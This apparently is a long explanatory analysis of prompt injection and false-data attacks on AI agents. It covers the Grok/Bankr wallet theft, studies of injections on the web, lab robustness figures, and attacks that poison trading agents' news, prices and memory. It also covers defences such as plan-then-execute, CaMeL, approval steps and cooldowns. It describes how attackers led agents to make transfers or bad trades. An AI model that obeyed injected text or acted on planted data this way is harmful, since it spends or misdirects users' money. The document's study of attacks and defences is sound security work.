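Base, the blockchain where the transfer took place, publicly records the amount, the time and the two wallets, but not why the bot made the payment. The explanation depends on a post that no longer exists. CryptoSlate's reporters could not read it and relied on other people's posts about it. Accounts of the membership token also differ. BeInCrypto says the attacker gave it to the wallet, while CryptoSlate says only that the attacker found it there beforehand. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* uses "reportedly" or "allegedly" for nearly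 every step.

Bankr confirmed that a prompt injection had led Grok to issue a transfer instruction. This account suits Bankr because it puts Grok's mistake ahead of Bankr's, but Bankr also admitted its own mistake.

Bankr's founder, known as 0xDeployer, said 80% of the money came back. The DRB Task Force, a group of DRB holders, disputed Bankr's account. It said the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details, and it called the case outright theft. Some reports described the remaining 20% as an informal bug bounty, the same label Eisenberg used for the money he wanted to keep from Mango.

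### Who could give the wallet orders

Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. In Bankr's words, "whoever controls that account controls the wallet". This rule is reasonable for most people, because only the owner can post from the account. But Grok's account replies to strangers all day, and they largely decide what those replies are about. Anyone who could get Grok to repeat a sentence could therefore give orders to its wallet.

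The post that Bankr treated as an order was authentic in that it came from Grok's account, just as Ostium's false prices carried a valid signature. But the Ostium attacker first had to break into Ostium's systems, while the Grok attacker only had to write to a chatbot that answers the public.

If BeInCrypto is right about the gift, a stranger could also expand what the wallet was allowed to do. Receiving a token normally carries little risk, so wallets accept tokens from anybody. Bankr treated holding this token as permission to make transfers, and nobody responsible for the wallet had to agree.

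An earlier version of Bankr's bot had ignored all replies from Grok to stop one language model from passing instructions to another. 0xDeployer said that the developers had left this block out when they rewrote the software. Bankr has since added a stronger one. But a block on one account doesn't cover others, so any other chatbot that posts publicly and has a Bankr wallet would need its own.

Bankr's documentation also describes a read-only mode and a list of approved recipients, either of which would have stopped a payment to an unknown wallet. After the theft, Bankr pointed owners to further settings, including one that stops the bot from acting on replies on X. But owners have to switch these controls on, and Bankr said that nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet.

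Grok did not obviously malfunction. People constantly ask chatbots to decode and translate things, and translating a payment instruction correctly is not an error. CryptoSlate writes that a model can do "ordinary model work" while the system around it gives the output too much authority. Better training might have made Grok refuse, but Bankr would still have accepted orders from anything Grok wrote.

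### Why a price cannot give an order

A false price can make a lending contract misvalue collateral, but it cannot change the contract's code. After overstating a token's value a trillionfold, the attacker at Bonzo still had to deposit the token and borrow against it.

An attacker who gets a sentence accepted as an order can ask for the money directly, because a sentence can name an action, an amount and a recipient. They do not need to find a rule that pays out when an input is wrong.

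Websites once had a similar weakness. They pasted visitors' text straight into database commands, so visitors could add commands of their own. Programmers dealt with this by marking the text as data. The database reads commands by exact rules, so properly marked text stays data whatever it contains.

Language models have no such rules. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) traces prompt injection to this lack of an enforced boundary.

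### How common injections are on the web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports a search of about half of a public web archive from October 2025. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, roughly equivalent to websites. The researchers looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials, news articles and other harmless uses. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight in every million pages searched.

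Searches of two other services, which scan for computers connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387 injections. Some fell into more than one category. The largest group, 8,894, was meant to disrupt any AI system that read the page, usually by making it produce nonsense. There were 4,093 instructions not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 injections meant to expose automated visitors. A further 1,521 were meant to improve the reputation of a product, person or website, and 13 to extract secrets. None of the categories concerned payments.

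Website owners had written most of the injections. Comments and other user contributions, the closest equivalent to the message sent to Grok, accounted for only 1.4%. That share may be a poor estimate for social media, where an attacker can delete a post within minutes. The search would also have missed any injection in unusual wording, including a disguised one like the message to Grok.

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether such text works by having 13 models summarise pages that contained injections, in 5,200 trials. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the model also received the page's underlying structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Converting a page to plain text removes the clues that a sentence came from a comment hidden from human readers, so developers who simplify pages to save money may make their agents easier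 to mislead.

These numbers suggest that an agent browsing ordinary pages will rarely encounter an injection, and that most injections fail. They are less reassuring for the owner of an agent that anyone can write to, because an attacker can target that agent directly instead of waiting for it to visit a page that contains an injection.

### What the laboratories report

Models have become much better at ignoring injected instructions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes an early benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which about a quarter of attacks on an agent built on GPT-4 succeeded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, which are hidden in material that an agent reads, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate therefore fell by a factor of 18 between the two models.

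OpenAI generated these attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses to train its models, so the score may partly reflect training against the same attacker. An outside company, Gray Swan, tested Astra with 1,810 attacks selected from its public contests. Given 15 attempts at each scenario, the attacker succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5 had the best result up to then on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection.

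The number of attempts matters because sending a message costs almost nothing. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 330 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, as results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, illustrate. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on it succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 79% after eight attempts, but it took 200 to reach 78.6%. Attacks evidently succeed quickly in some situations and only after many attempts in others.

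With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was still 57.1%, but in a restricted coding environment the same model withstood all 200. An agent's setting can therefore matter as much as the model, and a single percentage for a model is of limited use to someone deciding whether to give it a wallet. These figures are also not the probability of a breach in actual use, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out. Nobody knows how many attacks a given agent will face or how skilful they will be.

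### Fixing the plan before reading

A developer can also assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and limit the damage when it is. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six designs. The most restrictive lets the model only choose from a short list of prepared actions and never shows it the results.

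Most useful tasks require an agent to read something. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice that a plumber has emailed. In a plan-then-execute design, the agent writes its plan before opening any email:

1. Find the latest email from the plumber.
2. Take the amount and the account number from the invoice.
3. Pay that amount to that account.

If the email contains an order to forward the user's whole inbox to a stranger, the agent does not do so, because its plan has no such step and it can no longer add one. But an attacker who has tampered with the invoice can still change the amount and the account number. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a similar example of an agent that emails the day's calendar to the user's boss. An attacker who plants a malicious calendar entry cannot change the recipient but can rewrite the message.

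The dual-model design, which the software engineer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, separates reading from planning. One model has access to tools but never sees untrusted text. A second model reads the email but has no tools, so it cannot pay anyone even if it follows malicious instructions in the email. It extracts the account number and stores it under a label. The first model then writes "pay the account stored under this label", and ordinary software fills in the number when the payment is made.

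### Tracking where each value came from

With the dual-model design, the agent still pays whatever account is named in the email. CaMeL, a system published by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, adds protection by having the agent write its plan as a small computer program and having separate software check each action as the program runs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes these checks as filtering each request by its context and the origin of its data.

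In the invoice example, the software would record that the account number came from an email, not from the user. A rule could then allow payments only to accounts the user has already approved, which would block this payment. The rule works even if the attacker completely deceives both models, because neither model enforces it.

Such a rule might have stopped the Grok theft if Bankr had known who first wrote the order. A stranger wrote it, Grok reworded it, and Bankr received it as a new post from Grok's account. Software can label every value with its origin inside one system, but the label is lost when text passes through another company's chatbot and comes out as a new reply. Bankr's safest course was to treat everything from Grok as a stranger's words, as its old block did.

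These protections make agents less capable. An agent cannot plan every step in advance for a request such as "do what my accountant's email asks", because it doesn't know the steps until it has read the email. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* says isolation is effective but adds complexity and makes it harder to combine information from several sources. CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that some features of that language make programs hard to check before they run.

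Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept the loss of flexibility. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models, and they recommend building agents for narrower tasks. This seems right for an agent that spends money, since a bot that pays a few known suppliers does not need to invent new kinds of payment.

### Data that looks more trustworthy than it is

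Choi and colleagues found a gap in defences that separate instructions from data but treat all data as equally reliable. In an email, the mail service supplies the sender's address, while the sender can write anything in the body. An attacker may be able to write body text that the model treats as an address supplied by the service. The attacker gives no order, and the agent continues with the user's task but treats the message as coming from someone else.

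The difference can be written compactly. Let I be the instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text, which always arrives as part of U. In an ordinary prompt injection, the model behaves as if A belonged to the instructions:

model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I + A, T, U)

In what Choi and colleagues call agent data injection, it behaves as if A belonged to the trusted data:

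model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U)

A defence that keeps A out of I does not keep it out of T. Against the best agent defences the researchers tested, ordinary injections succeeded between 0.0% and 0.7% of the time, while data injections succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. The researchers also demonstrated the weakness in commercial products, including web agents that clicked on the wrong item and coding agents that mistook a stranger's comment for a project maintainer's. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

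Software that records where text came from, outside the model, should resist this better than a model that infers the origin from the text itself, provided the software also decides whether to act. If the rule is "pay only when the finance director asks", ordinary code can compare the sender's address with a stored one, but a model that reads the whole email and decides who sent it can be fooled.

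### Approval for payments

The simplest remaining safeguard is to ask the user before paying. OpenAI tested a confirmation policy, which instructs the model to get approval before actions such as purchases. The tests used realistic workplace software with ambiguous requests and confusingly similar items, so they measured mistakes more than attacks. The policy cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

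OpenAI designed the tests to be difficult, so 4.3% is not an estimate of how often the model misspends users' money. But the policy is itself text, and the model sometimes failed to follow it. CryptoSlate recommends putting the check outside the model. The agent would prepare a payment, and a separate part of the wallet would refuse to sign until a person approved it. The agent could not skip this step, and a spending limit enforced in the same place would cap the loss from a bad approval.

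Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded users may approve unsafe actions, and that constant approval requests defeat the purpose of automation. They suggest that tracking where data came from could make approvals more useful. For example, a user might quickly approve a request to "pay $480 to the plumber", but would have a reason to stop if the request added "this account number came from today's email and differs from the one you used in March".

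### False facts that contain no orders

Suppose the user asks for a good kettle under $50, and an attacker has planted several pages that praise a bad one. The agent fixes its plan in advance, and the pages do not change it. The pages contain no instructions, so a filter has nothing to catch. The software correctly records that the recommendation came from the web, but it would attach the same label to an honest review. The agent asks for approval, and the user, who knows only what the agent has reported, agrees.

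Every defence has worked as designed, but the user still gets a bad kettle. A record of a claim's origin, like a signature on a price report, does not make the claim true. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recognise this limit in an example where separate models each read one file and report whether it is an invoice. Text in a malicious file can no longer direct the agent, but it can still cause the file to be counted as an invoice. As they point out, the attacker could do the same by supplying an actual invoice.

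## AI trading agents given false news and prices

False information can lead a trading agent to make a bad trade without any injected instructions, because the agent's job is to act on what it reads. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) compared false information with injected instructions on the same agent. They built it around GPT-4o-mini, gave it a trend-following strategy and had it choose whether to buy, sell or hold each of 15 US stocks. False information, such as an invented news report, changed the decision in 62% of trials. Text that tried to override the agent's instructions changed it in 14%, or 16% excluding attacks on tools the agent did not have.

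The agent had no way to check whether the report was true, so these figures do not show that it reasoned badly. If a company's chief executive really had been arrested, selling the shares would often be sensible, and an agent that ignored such reports would be useless for trading on news.

More capable models were only somewhat more resistant to attack. Five strong attacks changed 65% of GPT-4o-mini's decisions, 44% of GPT-4o's and 45% of GPT-5's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every false item when the researchers marked it as adversarial, but changed its decision 46% of the time when the same items appeared as ordinary headlines. A benchmark that labels its own attacks can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

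### How a trading agent works

Mao and colleagues, in another survey titled *SoK*, rank financial agents by autonomy, from those that only give advice to those that manage a portfolio without a person approving each trade. A typical trading agent repeats five steps:

1. It fetches prices, trading volumes and indicators calculated from them.
2. It collects news and social media posts.
3. It reads its memory, which holds its current positions, past trades and earlier conclusions.
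4. The language model combines all this and decides what to buy or sell, and how much.
5. Ordinary software sends the order to a broker or exchange and records the result in memory.

False data can enter at any of the first three steps. Anyone who can publish a story may get false news into the feed. Someone who controls a data tool can falsify prices and news together, and someone who gets into the agent's memory can falsify its record of what it owns.

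An agent's memory also lets a false item affect trades days after it arrives. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with an invented case in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*. An agent reads an altered headline about the chipmaker Nvidia on day 1 and stores the conclusion that the company's outlook is good. It then buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and another 1,000 on day 5. However, in a test called AutoRedTrader, which Ren and colleagues summarise, 69% of the fake news items reached the agent's decision but only 26.7% changed the trade.

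### TradeTrap: false news, prices and records

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on returns. They tested an adaptive agent, whose model chooses which tools to use, and a procedural agent, which follows a fixed sequence of steps. Each started with $5,000 and traded about 100 stocks from the NASDAQ-100 index over one month of historical prices, without fees.

In the news test, the prices stayed accurate, but invented crises and breakthroughs replaced the news and social posts about certain stocks.

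| | Adaptive, no news | Adaptive, real news | Adaptive, false news | Procedural, false news |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Return over the month | 7.8% | 11.6% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Largest fall from a peak | 2.3% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Largest holding, average share of portfolio | 26% | 43% | 41% | 13% |
| Largest holding, highest share of portfolio | 39% | 80% | 77% | 19% |

The adaptive agent made about $317 less with false news than with real news, and about $128 less than with no news, but it still made a profit. It had put as much as 80% of its money into one stock when the news was true, so the false news does not explain its risky positions.

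Yan and colleagues' figures do not establish their conclusion that the procedural agent's fixed steps partly protected it. They describe the agent's 5.8% return as close to normal, but its normal return in their other tests was only 0.9% to 1.0%, and the comparison includes no run of this agent with real news.

In another test, a compromised tool supplied false prices together with matching social posts. It showed Microsoft and Apple shares falling by about 60%, and the adaptive agent spent 78% of its cash on them. The next day the tool showed a recovery, and the agent sold everything. On the third day the agent did nothing, acting as if it still owned the Apple shares. Checking the prices against the posts could not have helped, because the same tool supplied both. The test shows that an attacker can steer the agent, but the paper gives no table of returns for it, so it is unclear how much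 money the agent would lose.

False records of the agent's own holdings did the most damage. The researchers made the procedural agent's records show a constant holding in one stock, so it kept selling shares it did not have, in effect making a growing bet that the price would fall. The price rose, and the agent lost 61% of its money. Its positions averaged more than six times its capital, which a real broker would probably not have allowed. The adaptive agent's records instead showed that it never owned the stock, so it kept buying. Its return rose from 7.8% to 9.8% because it had bought heavily in a rising market.

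### One day of altered headlines

*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) tested a simpler system over a longer period. One model forecast share prices, and FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, scored headlines as good or bad news. A fixed formula combined the forecasts and scores to decide trades. The system started with $1 million and traded ten large US stocks from February 2024 to April 2025. It returned 19.2%, compared with 7.9% without the news scores.

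The simulated attacker could alter headlines about one company on one day, in ways that a human reader would not notice. One alteration stopped the system from matching a headline to its company, and the other made good news look bad. Across about 8,000 simulated attacks, covering each company on each day of the period, the first alteration reduced the final return by an average of 3.7 percentage points and the second by 3.2. The worst case, for headlines about Tesla on 28 February 2024, reduced the return by 17.7 points, to about 1.5% for the whole 14 months.

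One day of false news could have this much effect because the system averaged its news scores over a week. As with a time-weighted price, averaging weakened the false reading but kept it in use for longer. Each changed trade also affected how much money was available for later trades. The owner might never notice, because the system usually stayed profitable.

The size of the losses is somewhat suspect, however. The first alteration did little more than remove one company's headlines for a day, which an ordinary data outage could also do. If that costs an average of $37,000 on a $1 million portfolio, the strategy is fragile even without an attacker. One attack raised the return by 4.6 points, which also suggests that small changes of any kind could lead this system to very different results. The attacker would also need more access than someone posting a rumour, such as that of a dishonest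 editor or someone who has compromised a news feed.

### Which teams contain a false input

Many trading systems divide the work among several agents. Analysts summarise the data, researchers argue for and against a trade, a trader proposes one, and a risk manager makes the final decision. Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, attacked each role in turn in a system built on GPT-4.1. They used data on Bitcoin and four large technology-related stocks for 61 trading days in early 2026. An attack succeeded if it switched the final decision to the attacker's choice on a day when the system would otherwise have chosen something else.

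| Role attacked | Attack | Switched to sell | Switched to buy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| News analyst | False stories in 10% of articles | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| Social media analyst | Injected instructions in 10% of posts | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| Researcher | Orders to argue for the attacker's choice | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| Trader | A replaced objective | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| Risk manager | An override of its safety rules | 95.5% | 98.9% |

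The attacks on the researcher, trader and risk manager required access to the system, so the table does not rank the roles by weakness. It does show that giving one agent both the safety checks and the final decision is dangerous, because no later agent can correct its decision. Flooding the news feed was much less effective. When the share of false articles rose from 10% to 80%, the attack's success rate in switching decisions to buy rose only from 19.1% to 30.6%.

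Na and colleagues then tested four ways for three analysts, covering market data, social media and news, to reach a decision. The table shows how often false stories succeeded when they made up 10% of the news analyst's articles.

| How the team decides | GPT-4.1, sell | GPT-4.1, buy | Qwen3, sell | Qwen3, buy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Majority vote | 0.7% | 44.2% | 4.1% | 43.4% |
| Analysts revise their reports after reading one another's | 1.7% | 14.2% | 29.0% | 85.4% |
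| Each analyst passes its report to the next | 5.2% | 41.6% | 23.2% | 77.6% |
| One agent reads all three reports | 5.6% | 23.6% | 16.7% | 66.7% |

No arrangement was safest in every case. With GPT-4.1, voting almost completely blocked false reasons to sell but was the weakest arrangement against false reasons to buy. A misled analyst needs one honest analyst to agree with it to win the vote, and on 45% of the relevant days at least one already wanted to buy. Planted web pages can likewise win a vote when honest sources disagree. The buy-side figures for Qwen3, an open-weight Chinese model, are less certain because it so often chose to buy without being misled that only 45 to 106 cases remained to test.

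Three kinds of attack meant to make the system buy succeeded 70% of the time against a single GPT-4.1 agent, compared with 29% to 48% against the teams of agents.

Wang and Saxena found larger differences between teams in their news experiments. False information changed 75% of a single agent's decisions, but only 9% when an aggregator compared three analysts' reports before a trader decided. When the analysts debated for two rounds instead, it changed 74%. The analysts had all read the same false item, so their agreement added no evidence. The false story always appeared in some agent's report in both kinds of team, but the teams differed in how often the trader acted on it.

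A changed decision does not always lose money. For example, an order to sell has no effect if the portfolio holds no shares. Na and colleagues calculated how much changing one day's decision would alter the final value of a $100,000 portfolio. False news raised it by an average of $4 per attempt. Repeated attacks did more harm, shrinking the voting team's lead over holding the same asset from 12.3 percentage points to 0.3. In Wang and Saxena's two-month simulation, however, repeated false good news left $10,000 accounts an average of $1,309 better off, because it made the agents buy while prices were rising.

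An attacker who deceives a lending contract receives the loan itself. Deceiving a trading agent yields nothing directly, so the attacker has to profit by trading ahead of the agent or against it, which takes capital and good timing.

### Fifteen academic systems

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), Wang and Saxena rated the published designs of 15 academic trading systems on how well they would cope with market shocks and attacks. None had end-to-end validation of its data, isolation between its parts, or a way to contain an agent after an attacker had compromised it. No design both recorded where a news item came from and required a second source before acting. None described a way to halt trading without waiting for a language model, and TradingAgents, the most widely used of the systems, took more than four minutes to reach a decision.

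FinRobot and Alpha-GPT 2.0 received a low-risk rating for the harm that a compromised agent could do to others, because neither can place live orders. An attacker could still corrupt their analysis, but a person or another program would have to act on it before any money moved. The rating would no longer apply if a user connected the output to a brokerage account. StockAgent trades only in a simulation, but it received a high-risk rating because its agents share one market and a compromised agent can mislead the others through the price.

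A poor rating means a paper did not describe a control, but a company building on the design might have added one. Wang and Saxena therefore also examined the seven systems with published code. None contained software for placing real orders, and none enforced a loss limit or position limit outside the language model. QuantAgent's code lacked the risk agent and the stop-loss (an automatic sale after a set loss) that its paper described. These systems are research prototypes, so the review is better evidence about the designs developers copy than about the products brokers sell.

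### Herding

A false report can reach thousands of agents at once. If they run on similar models, many may make the same trade at the same moment, a pattern known as herding. Human traders usually disagree enough for some to buy while others sell. Agents may disagree less, because language models tend to make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them.

*Fake News, Real Crashes* argues that its results would lead to herding, but it measures only one account at a time. For their review, Wang and Saxena simulated a whole market. They first showed three current models an unsourced report that a company was under investigation, and asked what to do with a holding of 300 shares in it. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding.

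The researchers then put agents that followed these responses into a simulated market for one stock worth $100. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. Without any agents, the false report lowered the price by 0.1%. The price fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, in 92% of runs with 200, and in all runs with 300.

The speed of selling affected the price more than the number of shares sold. When one seller gradually sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, the price fell by 2.6%. When 400 agents with the same total holding sold nearly all of it within four minutes, the price fell by almost 10% because buyers could not absorb the sales quickly enough. When the agents' decision times varied between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, but 600 agents did so in 97%.

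The models did not always react the same way. In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. Shown a nearly identical message, DeepSeek and Gemini sold in more than 95% of cases. But Luna almost always held its shares and usually replied that the report needed confirmation, so a market made up only of Luna agents would have ignored the message.

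Some safety limits failed in the simulation. US exchanges pause trading in a large stock if its price moves too far from its average over the previous five minutes. This rule never caused a pause in 300 runs with the false report, because the average fell along with the price. Stop-losses that triggered at a 3% loss made the falls worse. The price dropped by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each wave of sales triggered the next. With 400 agents, an automatic freeze on new orders after a sharp fall reduced the average drop from about 9.6% to 1.1%.

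The simulated stock was thinly traded, and crashing a deeper market would take proportionally more agents. 1,500 agents were enough to crash a market five times as deep. That is about 1% of the agent-run accounts that the broker Robinhood had reported by September 2026, but those agents would all have to hold the same stock and respond in the same way. Nobody has measured how many real agents do both.

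### Losses outside the simulations

None of these studies reports that false news or a false price caused a deployed AI trading agent to lose money. Na and colleagues mention large losses by live agents, but these came from payments to the wrong people. In one case, fraudulent prompts allegedly led an agent to send 55.5 ETH to an attacker. In another, an agent accidentally sent $442,000 to someone who had begged for money. Both cases resemble the Grok theft more than an oracle attack.

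False news has moved markets before. A fake press release in 2000 wiped $2.2 billion off the value of the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes, and the 2013 tweet briefly erased an estimated $136 billion from the S&P 500 share index. It is unclear whether language-model agents would make such an event worse, or by how much.

Studies have measured trading agents' losses on replayed prices, which the agents' own orders cannot affect. Replays can overstate an agent's skill if its model learned from its training data what happened next. Ren and colleagues describe a study in which agents' risk-adjusted returns fell by 51% to 62% once the test moved past the end of the training data. If hindsight inflates an agent's return without an attack, it can also inflate the apparent loss from an attack. Na and colleagues avoided this problem by using only data from after the training period, but their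 tests covered three months and ignored trading costs.

A real loss caused by a false headline might also go unrecognised, because the trade looks like any other bad trade unless the owner has kept the headline, the contents of the agent's memory and the version of the model that made the decision. Ren and colleagues found no study of trading agents that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. US banking regulators replaced their guidance on the use of financial models in April 2026, but the new version does not cover AI agents.

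## Which defences carry over to AI agents and which fail

Each defence against false prices depends on a condition that usually holds in DeFi markets or software. A time-weighted average, for example, protects a lender because holding a price away from the market level costs an attacker money. A defence will work for an AI agent only if its condition still holds when the data are web pages, messages and files.

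| Defence | What it needs in DeFi | Does this hold for retrieved data? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-weighting | A false price costs more the longer it lasts | No, a false page costs almost nothing to keep online | Averaging fails. A plain delay helps if someone finds the fault in the meantime |
| Aggregation | Sources have money at risk, and no attacker controls most of the weight | Rarely, because pages carry no stake and an agent has to guess which are independent | Carries over to a fixed list of separate sources, but not to open web search |
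| Signed data | The signer knows the truth and keeps control of the key | Only for facts that the signer decides or knows first-hand | Carries over for identity, but not for truth in general |
| Circuit breakers | A rule can measure a value or action, and the attacker cannot change the rule | Yes for amounts, recipients and irreversible actions, but not for most claims | Carries over best, as a limit on actions |

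### Averages over time

Averaging requires numbers, which text often lacks. Even when text contains numbers, their average may be meaningless. If one page gives the maximum fine under a law as $2.5 million and another gives $8.7 million, the mean is $5.6 million, which neither page supports. An agent could instead trust the claim that has been online longest, but this would help only if keeping a false claim online were expensive.

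A false price is expensive to maintain in a liquidity pool because arbitrageurs profit at the manipulator's expense for as long as the price is wrong. Keeping a false web page online for a year costs little more than hosting. A reader who notices the error earns nothing by correcting it and usually cannot remove the page. The false claim may even become more convincing over time as other sites repeat it.

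Favouring old claims would also make an agent slow to accept true news. Caldarelli (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, points out that an outlying price is not necessarily wrong. The same is true of text, since the first accurate report of a bankruptcy contradicts earlier coverage.

A plain delay is more promising than an average because it works even when falsehoods cost an attacker little, as long as someone discovers them before the delay ends.

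### Waiting before installing new software

Software developers already use delays of this kind. Most programs rely on packages, code that other people publish in public registries such as npm, the main one for JavaScript. Update bots such as GitHub's Dependabot check for new versions and propose them to each project. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account and publishes a malicious version, the bots help spread it. A minimum-age rule, or cooldown, makes the bot or installer ignore any version younger than a set age.

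The minimum-age rule blocks an attack if people find and remove the malicious version before it reaches that age. On 31 March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of Axios, a package with more than 100 million downloads a week. According to GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning*, Dependabot updated the first public project five minutes later, and at least 895 public projects took a malicious version. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) says that people discovered the attack after about three hours. A 12-hour wait would have blocked this attack and an earlier one, s1ngularity, whose packages were live for about four hours.

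Larger collections of attacks show a similar pattern. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten attacks, eight of which had a window of opportunity of less than a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* draws on 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026 and concludes that waiting before installing new releases could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious ones.

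These are calculations about past attacks, and none compares infections in projects with and without the rule, so the real benefit is unmeasured. They also leave out attacks that nobody has discovered, which makes discovery look faster than it is.

Few projects used the rule while it was optional. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. By 30 April 2026, ten months after GitHub introduced the option, 135 (9%) had adopted it. They usually chose seven days, and none abandoned the rule completely. Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 cases with a stated reason. Many of these projects were responding to a warning from an automated checker.

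Suppliers have since made a waiting period the default. According to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026), since July 2026 Dependabot has waited three days before proposing a new release, unless a project chooses otherwise. Version 11 of pnpm, a JavaScript package installer, ignores packages less than a day old by default. Makers of AI agents could also turn safeguards on by default, since most users never switch on optional ones, and the settings that would have protected Grok's wallet were optional.

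### Who finds the fault during the delay

Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who wait to install new versions depend on others to install them first and suffer the harm. Willison (2026) says waiting is probably the best current defence, but describes it as a hope that "someone else" will spot the attack.

How strong this objection is depends on who discovers the attacks. Suppose victims do, and the time to discovery doubles whenever the number of early users halves. If only 1% of today's early users remained, an attack that now takes three hours to discover would take 300 hours, or 12.5 days, which is longer than the usual seven-day wait. If automated scanners discover the attacks, the number of early users hardly matters, and everyone can wait without losing protection. GitHub mentions maintainers, researchers and scanners but does not say how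 much each contributes.

Paterson would move the delay into the registry, which would hold every new version for a few days, let scanners examine it and notify the package's maintainers in case they had not authorised it. The Debian operating system similarly holds packages for two to ten days before they enter its testing edition. A central queue does not rely on volunteers to install new versions first. It also protects people who bypass their own project's age rule by installing a package by hand.

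A delay also holds back fixes, so Dependabot exempts security updates from its waiting period. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects that waiting cannot distinguish an urgent fix from an attack. The objection is correct, although Sonatype sells a competing product.

AI coding agents often have the opposite problem. They recall version numbers from their training data, according to *YUL* (2026), and so may choose an old version with known flaws that a later release has fixed. *YUL* proposes a tool that blocks outdated versions. An agent that installs software therefore needs protection both from releases too new for anyone to have examined and from old ones with known flaws.

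An attacker can also wait out the delay. GitHub says the delay does little against a backdoor that stays dormant, and Datadog expects attackers to postpone harmful behaviour as age rules become more common. An attacker with a dormant backdoor spends almost nothing while waiting, whereas a manipulator has to spend money to hold a false price.

### Why web pages are harder to delay

A registry records when each version arrived, and many people examine the same file. If the file is malicious, the registry can withdraw it. Nesbitt found that age rules spread fastest where registries already published upload times. Even there, a version released yesterday can appear months old, because one Dependabot feature uses the date of the underlying code instead of the release date.

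Ordinary web pages are much less reliable in this respect, because the owner chooses the displayed date and can rewrite the text at any time. Add-ons for agents, called skills, can also change what they do after installation. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that a skill may load outside code each time it runs, so a review at installation does not show what will run later.

Minimum-age rules carry over to files with fixed versions and many users, such as packages and self-contained skills. They work poorly for an agent that trades on news, because most news loses its value within three days. They also don't protect against a page that nobody else reads.

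Paterson applies the queue to notes that AI agents write for one another. He is developing a shared library of these notes, in which moderators check each upload for attacks and the agent's owner checks it for secrets such as passwords. This could work for a small library, but the web has no central point where anyone could hold new pages for review.

### Counting sources that have nothing at stake

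When an oracle weights liquidity pools by their reserves, an attacker needs money to influence the reported price. To give a new pool half the total weight, the attacker has to deposit as much as all the other pools hold together. If the attacker then falsifies the new pool's price, arbitrageurs can take some of that money.

A web page has no reserve that an agent can measure. Reputation is a partial substitute, because an established newspaper damages its reputation when it publishes a falsehood. But an agent cannot tell from the page how large that damage would be, and a new site has no reputation to lose.

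Caldarelli describes how some oracle networks create a stake for reporters by making each one lock up a deposit, which it forfeits for submitting bad data. One person posing as a hundred reporters then needs a hundred deposits. The network still needs a way to decide which reports were false. If it records reputation as tokens, reporters can sell their reputation or have it stolen.

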